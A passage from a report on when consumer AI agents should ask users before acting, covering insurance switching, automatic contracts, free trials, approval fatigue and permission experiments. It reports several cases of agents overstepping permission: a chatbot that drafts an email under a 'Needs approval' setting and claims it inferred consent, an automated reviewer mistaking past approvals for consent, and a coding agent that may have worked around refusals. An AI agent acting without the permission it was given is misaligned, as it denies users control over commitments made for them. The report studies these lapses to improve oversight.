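Suppose the cheaper car policy raises the excess from $500 to $1,500, and the user makes a claim about once every ten years. The higher excess then costs an average of $100 a year, which leaves $140 of the $240 saving. Suppose also that the new policy excludes paid deliveries, which the old one covered, and that an uncovered accident would cost the user $200,000. The value of the switch now depends on how likely such an accident is:

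| Chance of an uncovered accident in a year | Average cost a year | Net result of switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $140 gain |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $120 gain |
| 1 in 2,000 | $100 | $40 gain |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $60 loss |

The switch stops being worthwhile, on average, at a chance of about 1 in 1,400. No purchase history is precise enough to show whether a user's chance is higher or lower than that, but asking whether they ever deliver food might settle it. If they never do, the remaining question is whether they could pay $1,500 after a crash.

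### When brokers switched people without asking

American health insurance shows what can happen when intermediaries are able to change people's policies without involving them. Under the Affordable Care Act, people in most states buy subsidised health plans through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Brokers, who earn commissions from insurers, can enrol people or change their plans.

CMS (2024), the agency that runs the website, reports that between January and August 2024 it received 90,863 complaints that someone had changed a person's plan without consent. It received another 183,553 complaints that someone had enrolled a person without consent. These totals may include unfounded complaints, and they leave out anyone who never noticed.

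Some of those who did notice had also lost coverage or faced tax bills. The new plans didn't always cover people's doctors or prescriptions, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. KFF Health News described an unauthorised sign-up that led to a $700 tax bill. This can happen because the subsidy is a tax credit paid in advance, and people may have to repay it if they weren't entitled to it.

CMS could repair much of the damage. It restored old coverage retroactively, cancelled unwanted policies and corrected tax forms, as it had promised that April (CMS, 2024). By autumn, it was taking about 16 days to fix a switch and 52 to fix an enrolment. A driver whose AI agent wrongly cancelled a private car policy would have no such agency to reinstate it.

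When this happened, a federal rule in force since June 2023 already required brokers to obtain a consumer's consent before helping with an enrolment, and to document it through some action by the consumer, such as a signature or a recorded call. The record had to state the scope, purpose and duration of the consent, who gave it to whom and when, and how the consumer could withdraw it. Brokers held these records themselves and had to keep them for ten years, but they could make a change on the website without producing them.

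On 19 July 2024, CMS changed the website to block brokers from altering an enrolment unless they were already associated with it. A new broker now had to join a three-way call with the consumer and the government's call centre, or the consumer had to submit the change directly. By October, plan changes involving brokers had fallen by nearly 70%, and complaints about unauthorised changes by about 30%. The fall in plan changes overstates how much abuse the block prevented, because it must include some changes that people wanted but found too much trouble. The fall in complaints may understate it, since people often discover a switch late.

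Changes to who received the commission fell by nearly 90%. Consumers often hadn't known about these changes, which could move a commission from one broker to another without changing the plan. CMS also suspended 850 brokers between June and October 2024 on suspicion of fraud or abuse. It later hid most of each Social Security number on the site, according to Ritter Insurance Marketing's *How Agents Can Protect Clients from Unauthorized ACA Plan Switching*. In 2025, a federal rule let CMS expel brokers if the evidence showed they had more likely than not broken the rules.

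The brokers' trade association also suggested that many of the complaints came from technical weaknesses that let automated systems make the switches. The association had an interest in blaming software, but if it was right, the episode is an even closer precedent for AI agents. Either way, the consent rule alone didn't prevent the complaints. An insurer that accepts applications from agents could learn from the July change by refusing to switch a policy until the user has confirmed it through a channel the agent doesn't control.

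### Smart defaults

Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Getting the Most from Marketplaces*, proposed that regulators switch some people's health plans without asking them, arguing that people often choose badly for themselves. Employees at one large company lost an average of $2,032 by staying in their old plans when better ones became available. At another, many chose plans that would cost them more than an alternative no matter how much care they needed. People also give too much weight to the monthly premium and too little to what they would pay when ill.

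Under the proposal, an algorithm would look for a better plan during the yearly enrolment period. The regulator would make that plan the person's default only if it met three conditions:

1. The expected financial benefit is above a set amount.
2. The most the person could lose, compared with their present plan, is below a set amount, which depends on things like income and family.
3. The new plan covers every provider the person has used regularly in the past two years, and its network isn't much narrower in general.

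In an example from Medical Xpress (2016), a patient would move to a new plan only if it cut the expected yearly cost by at least $1,000 and raised the worst-case cost by no more than $500. A patient who expects to spend $6,000 a year, and $8,000 at worst, would move only to a plan with an expected cost of $5,000 or less and a worst case of $8,500 or less. The patient could switch back or pick any other plan.

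The car policy would fail this test. It saves $240, not $1,000, and it adds $1,000 to the cost of an ordinary claim and far more to the cost of an uncovered one. Its average gain of $140 wouldn't make up for the extra risk, because the limit on that risk is a separate condition.

Handel and Kolstad also simulated how 10,000 women aged 19 to 44 would fare if the regulator required different predicted gains. The simulation included six plans, and everyone stayed in the plan the regulator chose. The last column below is calculated from their results.

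| Predicted gain required | Better off | Worse off | Worse off, as a share of everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 54.7% | 22.5% | 29% |
| $200 | 38.8% | 11.8% | 23% |
| $400 | 24.7% | 5.6% | 18% |
| $800 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 20% |

Requiring a larger predicted gain harms fewer people, as Handel and Kolstad emphasise, but mostly because it switches fewer people. Even when the algorithm predicted a gain of at least $800, about one in five of those affected ended up worse off, so a large predicted gain does not make it nearly certain that the switch is right.

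At the $800 level, people who ended up worse off lost an average of 9.4% of the average premium, or between $240 and $420. If asking a question costs 50 cents, an agent facing a loss of that size should be about 99.8% sure before acting without asking, but the algorithm was right about 80% of the time. A regulator can still defend the policy, because many people never respond to its letters and it has to give them some plan. Acting without asking is much harder to justify for an agent that talks to its user every day, because it can easily ask.

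The right to switch back offers limited protection because people often don't use it. Handel and Kolstad cite a Kentucky programme that assigned people to plans under Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes, and gave them 90 days to leave their plan. Over a long period, 30% of enrollees remained in plans that didn't include their regular doctor. Few people switched after automatic assignment in Massachusetts either, according to *Automatic Choice and Health Insurance Market Outcomes*. People may also not use an agent's offer to undo an insurance switch.

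The Massachusetts policy raised enrolment by 12% by automatically moving people to a free plan. Many had been losing their insurance because they hadn't switched themselves. An agent might face a similar choice if the user's car insurance expires at midnight and the agent can't reach them. Renewing the existing policy, or buying the shortest extension, keeps the user insured without committing them to unfamiliar terms. Switching to a cheaper policy would go further than the emergency requires.

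Handel and Kolstad acknowledge that, under their proposal, insurers might lobby the regulator to favour their products, or improve whatever the algorithm measures and cut whatever it ignores. They add that competition could suffer if the algorithm steers many people to the same few plans. Popular AI agents could cause similar problems. If millions of them compare price and excess but not exclusions, insurers have a reason to offer a low price, a low excess and many exclusions.

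Who gains from a switch also matters. Handel and Kolstad cite an estimate that assigning low-income patients to drug plans by the medicines they take would save an average of $738 a year each, of which $710 would go to the government. Assigning patients this way may be good policy, but the savings aren't a reason to assume that the patients would agree. Both researchers worked for Picwell, a company that made software for choosing health plans.

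### When an agent's click binds its user

If an agent accepts a contract that its user never saw, the user may still be bound by it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two parties' software, which it calls *electronic agents*, form a contract. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Other law determines the contract's terms, so an unfair clause doesn't become valid just because software accepted it.

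The Act lets a person avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from it. The Act refers to errors made by the individual, so it's unclear whether it would help someone whose own agent ticked the wrong box.

The United Nations commission on trade law has drafted a newer text for countries to adopt, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the user didn't know about the particular step or the result was unexpected.

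Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, if an agent orders 1,000 software licences for a household of three, the seller should realise that something has gone wrong. The article would probably not help the user with the free trial, because the company sees only a new customer and a ticked box, like thousands of others that day.

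The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association of lawyers, has written rules that protect consumers more. Its members adopted them in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main articles. A supplier must build the assistant so that the consumer either confirms a contract or can object to it, or else must let the consumer opt out entirely. Other articles cover the supplier's conflicts of interest and its duty to warn users about trading partners it knows are problematic. If the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected, the rules limit how far its actions bind the consumer.

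At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this would be fair to a business that cannot know that the assistant has gone wrong. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the rules might be too rigid and could hold back innovation. The institute's rules aren't law. The institute is now working with the UN commission on contract terms that companies could use, a project due to run until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

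### Tool or agent?

American lawyers increasingly treat AI agents as tools. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues that an AI agent is an instrument its user deploys, not a legal agent of either the user or the developer (reviewed in Mik, *A Warning on Agentic AI*, 2026). An appeals court took a similar view in August 2026, in a dispute over Perplexity's agent, which shops on Amazon for its users. The court found it likely that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026), and described the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). That case was about computer-access law, so it doesn't decide when a contract binds the user.

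The tool view could leave users with less protection than they would have with a human assistant. In the Massachusetts nursing-home case, the arbitration agreement failed because the wife had no authority to sign it for her husband. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if a court treats the agent's click as the user's own, the user may have to rely on rules about mistakes, unfair terms or poor notice instead. The agent's own software then has to limit what the agent may accept.

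According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, it is an open question when a user's earlier delegation, combined with the agent's later actions, amounts to the user's agreement to particular terms. Recent rulings on human customers offer only partial guidance because they depend on what a person would have noticed on the screen.

One of those rulings came in a case that closely resembles the free trial. Devin Rose created a free account for the chatbot Grok in March 2025 and paid $30 in July for a month of premium service. He says it wasn't clear that the subscription would renew, that cancelling was too difficult and confusing, and that the company charged him for three more months. The company invoked an arbitration clause (Goldman, 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). In October 2026, the judge refused to send the case to arbitration because the sign-up page's notice about terms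 wasn't conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026). The judge hasn't ruled on Rose's other claims.

If an agent had created that account, the company might have had a better argument. An agent can read every link on a page, however small or pale the text, so the company could say that the terms were conspicuous to the software that accepted them. The user could answer that nobody showed them the terms. Courts haven't settled which argument wins, but a user who lets an agent sign up may lose the defence that saved Rose from arbitration.

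Other rulings from 2026 show how much depends on the design of a page. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes one appeals court that rejected an arbitration agreement because the link to the terms was too hard to notice, and another that enforced an arbitration clause. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, customers of the same company got different results because they had seen different screens. Some had accepted updated terms that also applied to past events. An agent that dismisses a "we've updated our terms" message to continue its task could therefore give up the user's right to sue over something that has already happened.

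Courts can also hold people to terms they accepted while being scammed. Proskauer's *Beyond the Screen* (2026) reports that a fraud victim who paid through a Bitcoin machine had to go to arbitration with its operator because the victim had accepted the terms on the screen. An agent that falls for a scam could put its user in the same position.

Official guidance so far is mostly for sellers, so developers have less guidance on what a consumer's own agent may accept. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, is for businesses whose agents handle tasks like answering queries and processing refunds. It advises regular human oversight, according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*.

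### Terms that nobody reads

People often accept terms without reading them, so making an agent ask first may seem pointless. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Its terms included giving up their first-born child as payment and sharing their data with employers and a spy agency, and 98% of the students missed both clauses.

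These studies show that people seldom consider the terms before they tick the box, but they have still chosen the company and know that they are making a contract with it. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1960 that customers specifically agree to the few points they have discussed and the general type of deal, and give blanket assent to anything else in the form that isn't unreasonable. When an agent signs a user up for a service because it guesses that they would be interested, the user hasn't agreed even to the type of deal.

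The effort of filling in forms also limits how many contracts a person enters. Few people would sign up for fifty free trials in a week, but an agent could do so in an afternoon.

The objection is stronger against a rule that makes the agent ask about every set of terms. If the agent forwards 9,000 words and asks "Do you accept?", most users will say yes without reading, and the company will have better evidence against them. The agent would also ask constantly, because almost every website has terms. Google requires confirmation for legal terms in general, which is safe but could mean a question at every new shop.

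### Asking only about unusual clauses

An agent can read the whole contract, which almost no customer does. It could then accept ordinary terms and ask only about clauses the user wouldn't expect. This idea has some support in American contract law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a clause in a standard form isn't part of the agreement if the company has reason to believe the customer would have refused the deal had they known about the clause.

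An agent that asks only about unusual terms could miss common ones that can harm the user. It could miss an arbitration clause, because these appear in so many American consumer contracts, or an automatic renewal clause. It would also ask about odd but harmless clauses, such as a ban on using a photo editor to design weapons. As with actions, the agent should sort clauses by how they could affect the user.

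Reading a contract isn't perfectly reliable either. Suppose a contract has three clauses that matter to the user, and the agent spots each one 95% of the time. It will miss at least one in 14% of contracts. If the contract also has 80 harmless clauses and the agent wrongly flags 2% of them, it will ask an average of 1.6 needless questions per contract. For someone whose agent accepts 20 contracts a month, that is about three contracts with a missed clause and 32 needless questions. These error rates are invented, but Sánchez found that models were overconfident when reading financial documents, which is a reason not to assume much lower rates.

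Terms can also change after the agent has read them. Many contracts let the company revise the terms, and some refer to documents on separate pages. An agent should save a copy of what it accepted and compare later versions with it.

A workable rule would start with what the user asked for. Someone who tells an agent to buy coffee from their usual shop has presumably accepted that shop's ordinary conditions of sale. The agent should still ask before accepting any clause that:

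- creates a charge that recurs or starts later;
- gives up a right to go to court or join a group claim;
- lets the company use, keep or sell the user's data or files beyond what the service needs;
- makes the user pay to leave, or responsible for the company's losses;
- applies to past events, or to other people.

A user who doesn't want to be asked these questions can answer some in advance with standing rules. "Never accept arbitration for a free trial" has little downside, since the user can usually do without the trial. But a user who says "Accept whatever the terms are" can't know what they are authorising, and the agent should at least tell them which of these clauses the rule could cover.

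### The free trial

Suppose the free trial's terms give the company a permanent licence to use anything the user uploads, in addition to the $15 monthly charge and the arbitration clause.

The charge is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose that people who don't want to keep the service forget to cancel 30% of the time, and that those who forget pay for six months on average. The free trial then costs people who don't want to keep the service an average of $27. If asking the user counts as a 50-cent cost, the agent should start the trial without asking only if it is at least about 98% sure that the user wants the service itself, not just a free week of it.

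When the agent asks for permission to sign up, it can greatly reduce this cost by also asking for permission to cancel before the first charge unless the user decides to stay. A user who forgets about the trial then loses access to the service instead of paying $15 a month. But the agent should first check how cancelling works. Some companies end a trial as soon as the customer cancels, and Rose's complaint shows why it's risky to assume that leaving will be easy. A card with a spending limit is a useful backup, although blocking a payment doesn't necessarily end the contract.

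US law gives only partial protection against unwanted renewals. Since 2010, a statute has required online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. An FTC rule would have also required cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025. As with paid extras, an agent that ticks the consent box on a guess defeats the purpose of requiring consent.

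The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases also covers subscriptions. But the EU's highest court ruled in *Sofatutor* (2023) that a customer whose free trial turns into a paid subscription has this right only once, provided that the seller clearly stated at the start that the trial would become paid. If the agent saw that statement and didn't pass it on, the user could discover the charge after the only withdrawal period had ended. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) discusses a planned EU Digital Fairness Act, which would also cover subscriptions.

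An arbitration clause may still apply after the user cancels the service. After a woman died in 2023 following a meal at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex, her husband sued. Disney argued that he had to go to arbitration, partly because he had accepted its terms when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service in 2019. Nobody signing up for the trial would have expected it to affect a wrongful-death claim. Disney dropped the argument in August 2024 after public criticism, so no court decided whether the clause covered the claim.

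Some American contracts let customers reject arbitration by writing to the company within a set time, often 30 days. If this one does, the agent can offer to sign up and send the rejection the same day. EU law protects consumers more, because unfair standard terms don't bind them, and a clause forcing them into arbitration may be unfair.

The data licence matters only if the user uploads something, so the agent could suggest trying the service with sample files. Uploading the user's own photographs would be riskier, because the company may keep its rights to them after the account closes and other people may appear in them.

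| Term | When the cost appears | What cancelling undoes | What the agent can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 monthly charge | When the trial ends | Future charges | To cancel before the first charge |
| Arbitration | When there is a dispute, perhaps years later | Often nothing | To reject the clause, if the terms allow it |
| Data licence | When the company uses the files | Possibly nothing | To use sample files |

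With these precautions, many users would reasonably agree to the contract. The agent still needs their agreement, because the precautions reduce the loss but don't show the company or a court that the user wanted the contract. If the terms allow neither easy cancellation nor a way to reject arbitration, the agent can read reviews of the service instead, which requires no contract.

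## Asking so that the answer means something

If an agent asks before accepting a free trial's terms and the user taps "yes" without reading, the company has a record of consent, but the user has decided very little. How much the answer means depends on what the agent told the user in the question, when it asked, and how many questions it had already asked.

### How often people say yes

The best figures come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presents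 for approval.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly, in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

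Researchers call this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that it can make an agent less safe when the agent asks more often. Suppose an agent asks about every command, and a user who has just approved 50 routine ones catches a dangerous one 5% of the time. A filter could let most routine commands run without asking, but wrongly let one dangerous command in ten run too. If users then catch 17% of the dangerous commands they see, they stop about 15% of all dangerous commands, three times as many as before.

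Many people try to avoid the questions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request included too little information, usually because it showed a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

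People check some permission requests more carefully than others. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. But 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. An agent should therefore ask few questions and make the serious ones easy to recognise.

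### When to ask

OpenAI's *Computer use* guide tells developers that an agent should not ask for confirmation at the start of a task if it can make safe progress without it. The agent should do as much of the safe work as it can and ask immediately before the risky step. By then it can tell the user what they would be approving. An agent that asks at the start, "May I switch your insurance if I find something cheaper?" is asking the user to approve a policy that neither of them has seen.

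An agent should usually ask about missing facts before it asks for permission. Whether the user delivers food for money determines which policies are worth comparing, and the agent can collect other quotes while it waits for the answer. It should ask for permission to switch only once it has a price and terms.

The user's approval can also go out of date. In a newer version of the guide, OpenAI's sample code checks the page again just before clicking, in case it has changed since the user approved. If the insurer raises its price while the agent is waiting for an answer, the user has approved an offer that no longer exists, and the agent must ask again. The guide also tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success, which for insurance means checking that the new policy has the right start date and cover.

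An agent should combine steps in a single request for permission only if they are imminent and well defined. It should ask in one question about buying the new policy and cancelling the old one, because doing only one would leave the user with two policies or none. It shouldn't also ask to handle future renewals, because nobody knows next year's price.

### What to say

OpenAI's guide says a confirmation should explain the action, the risk, and how the agent will apply the data or change. Here is a poor question about the insurance:

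> Great news! I found car insurance that costs $240 a year less. Shall I go ahead?

Nothing in it is false, but it mentions only the benefit, and "go ahead" could mean getting a quote or cancelling a policy. A better question, with invented companies, would be:

> Shall I switch your car insurance from Alder to Birch on 1 March?
>
> - You would pay $240 less a year.
> - After an accident, you would pay the first $1,500 yourself. With Alder, you pay the first $500.
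> - Birch doesn't cover accidents while you deliver food for money. Alder does.
> - I would tell Birch that you drive 12,000 miles a year and have had no accidents. Please check this.
> - I would cancel Alder only after Birch confirms your cover. If you change your mind later, Alder may charge you more.
>
> **Switch** / **Stay with Alder** / **Change something**

This takes about half a minute to read, or about 50 cents' worth of the user's time. That is worth spending to avoid an unwanted policy, but it is too much for every coffee order.

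The question also shows what would be hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can reverse an action and how. The third button lets the user correct the mileage without starting again. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which offers one check for simple approval and another that lets a person change the details first.

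### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

Standing rules might reduce approval fatigue, since a user who has told an agent never to delete anything doesn't have to spot each deletion. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through the same 18 actions in a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

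Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving each action.** 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** For 44 people, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

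| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review, after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. When Yan corrected for the risk that one of several comparisons would look meaningful by chance, the 20.1-point difference was still statistically reliable but the 14.5-point difference wasn't. People completed nearly all the required actions whichever method they used.

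The rules blocked so little because most of them only required the assistant to ask before acting. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions it carried out for this group, users had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked:

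| Overreach action | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Adding $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buying a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Reading bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Reading private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Permanently deleting an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
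| Posting publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people whose rules had already determined whether the assistant could read their bank records. Ten people had chosen "never" for private information, so the assistant didn't ask them. Across all 35 people in the group, it read the bank records of 17 (49%), still more than with the other two methods.

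The people who answered the most questions approved the least overreach, so approval fatigue doesn't explain the result. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason. Some people in the standing-rules group had also changed their minds. The assistant asked them 56 times about something they had earlier said it should never do, and they approved it 24 times.

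The experiment has several limits. The lounge pass cost participants nothing, so they had less reason to refuse it than a real traveller would. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment. The late recruits probably don't explain the result, because the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 people originally recruited. However, only 16 of those 94 had set standing rules.

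It's also possible that people wanted the extra actions. Yan classified an action as overreach if the day's goals didn't require it, whatever the user thought. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which may have seemed helpful. Someone who says yes to travel insurance has authorised it, so an agent that asks and then buys it has done nothing wrong. But all three groups saw the same descriptions of the same actions. If people approve much more often after setting rules, their answers depend on how the agent asks for permission as well as on what they want.

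People in all three groups rated their sense of control highly, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between groups, so a company can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether its questions protect anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them.

Yan concludes that "ask" decides nothing in advance, so it isn't a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". All the private-data actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the assigned task, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Yan suggests that before people choose a rule, the software could show them examples of the questions they would get later.

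### Turning approvals into standing rules

An agent could also learn rules from a user's answers. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing six permission assistants with simulated users, and found that no design was best in every situation. Yan describes one of these assistants, which turns a single decision into a broader rule, and notes that the rule may not fit a later case. For example, a user might let an agent forward details of a family reunion to a cousin. If the agent then followed a rule to "forward family emails to relatives", it could send the cousin a letter about someone's illness.

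An automated reviewer can also mistake an earlier approval for consent to a new action. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action before, but Anthropic says that one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

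Even a long run of approvals may not show what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users can approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. Someone who approves 97% of requests without reading them has about a 74% chance of approving ten in a row.

An agent can make better use of repeated approvals by suggesting a narrow rule and asking the user to confirm it, as Yan recommends. After the third coffee order, the agent could ask, "Shall I order this coffee from this shop every month without asking, for up to $20, until next December?" The system in *Options, Not Clicks* similarly gives every "Always Allow" a specific boundary, whereas an ordinary "Always Allow" button can permit every use of a tool.

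An approval is suitable for a rule if future cases will resemble the approved one in everything that mattered to the user:

| The user has approved | A reasonable standing rule | What still needs a question |
|---|---|---|
| An order of coffee | Buy the same coffee within set limits | A different product or a higher price |
| Sending a passport number to a hotel | Usually none | Each new recipient |
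| Switching car insurance | Renew this policy if the terms are the same and the price rises by no more than 5% | Any new policy |
| A free trial | Cancel future trials before the first charge | Each new contract |

A "never" rule can safely be broader, because the usual harm from making it too broad is that the agent fails to do something useful. In Yan's experiment, such rules blocked 11 required actions. Yan suggests allowing one-time exceptions so the user can make an unusual purchase without abandoning the rule.

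An agent should be especially careful about inferring that a user wants fewer questions. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats how often to ask for confirmation as a preference that an agent can learn from how someone talks to it. That makes sense for minor checks, such as asking the user to approve each paragraph of a draft. But if an agent stops asking about insurance because the user sounds impatient, it is acting on a guess when it needs permission.

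Something similar happened when Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. A draft does little harm, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects the agent to ask. The researchers found that the five agents often left users to choose between frequent questions and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

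### When a rule should expire

A standing rule saves questions, but the user may stop wanting what it allows. Suppose an agent renews a $5 monthly subscription, 2% of users stop wanting it each month, and a question costs 50 cents. The table shows the average yearly cost of questions and unwanted payments, assuming that the user still wants the subscription each time they renew the rule:

| How often the agent asks | If the user never notices unwanted payments | If the user cancels after the first one |
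|---|---|---|
| Every month | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Every three months | $3.19 | $2.79 |
| Once a year | $6.68 | $1.50 |

If the user notices mistakes, asking once a year costs the least. If they don't, asking every three months costs less than half as much as asking once a year. Rules for deliveries, which the user is likely to notice, can therefore last longer than rules for payments or data sharing that they may not notice. A rule should also end early if the seller, the terms or the user's circumstances change in a way that matters.

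The user must be able to cancel a rule at any time. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. They also found that old sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept access to files, and that users could not revoke it in the app. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, lets users remove apps from an "Always allow" list in its settings.

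Deleting a permission may not end an agent's access if another permission covers the same thing. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, leaves users to manage such overlaps. If a user has allowed access to their October calendar and, separately, to the whole year's, the agent can still access October after the user deletes the October permission. The software should therefore tell the user what the agent can still do after they delete a permission.

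### What silence and refusal mean

If the user doesn't answer a request for permission, the agent still doesn't have it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) builds this into its simulated user, who receives no messages while asleep and makes no decision about requests sent then. The simulator also gives no permission for actions it doesn't recognise. A real agent should say what will happen if the user doesn't reply, for example, "This quote ends on Friday. If I don't hear from you, I'll leave your insurance as it is."

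A refusal can be harder to interpret. One practitioner interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was respecting his refusals or had found a way around them. The paper recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If a user refuses to enter their passport number in a hotel's form, the agent shouldn't email the hotel a scan instead. But a user who turns down Birch may still want other insurers' quotes, so the agent can offer "Not this policy" and "Stop looking" as separate answers.

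When an automated reviewer blocks an action, Anthropic tells Claude to look for a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. A limit like this would also help a household agent, since repeated refusals suggest that it has misunderstood the task.

### When undo or a delay can replace a question

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a chance to undo the action afterwards. This interrupts the user less than a question does, because they need to respond only if something is wrong.

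Whether announcing an action is good enough depends on how many mistakes the user catches. If the agent orders the usual coffee without telling the user, the expected loss is about 36 cents (a 1-in-14 chance of losing $5). If it announces the order a day ahead and the user stops half of the unwanted orders, the loss falls to about 18 cents. Even if reading the message costs the user 5 cents, the total is about 23 cents, which is less than the 50 cents for a question.

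The same method works badly for insurance. If the agent is 95% sure and an unwanted switch costs $500, catching half the mistakes still leaves an expected loss of $12.50. The agent also doesn't gain permission to switch by waiting, unless the user has agreed in advance that silence counts as a yes and has a fair chance to object.

A countdown should begin only when the user has seen the message. Ten seconds may be enough to stop an email the user has just watched the agent write, but it doesn't protect someone who is asleep. Undo is useless for anything another person has already read, so the agent needs permission before it sends the passport number. And if an agent announces 50 small actions a day, users will probably start ignoring the announcements, just as they approve requests without reading them.

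## Testing whether an agent asks when it should

An agent can err by acting when it should have asked (a missed question) or by asking when it had permission and was sure enough to act (a needless question). A test has to count both, because an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score if only missed questions counted.

### DelegationBench

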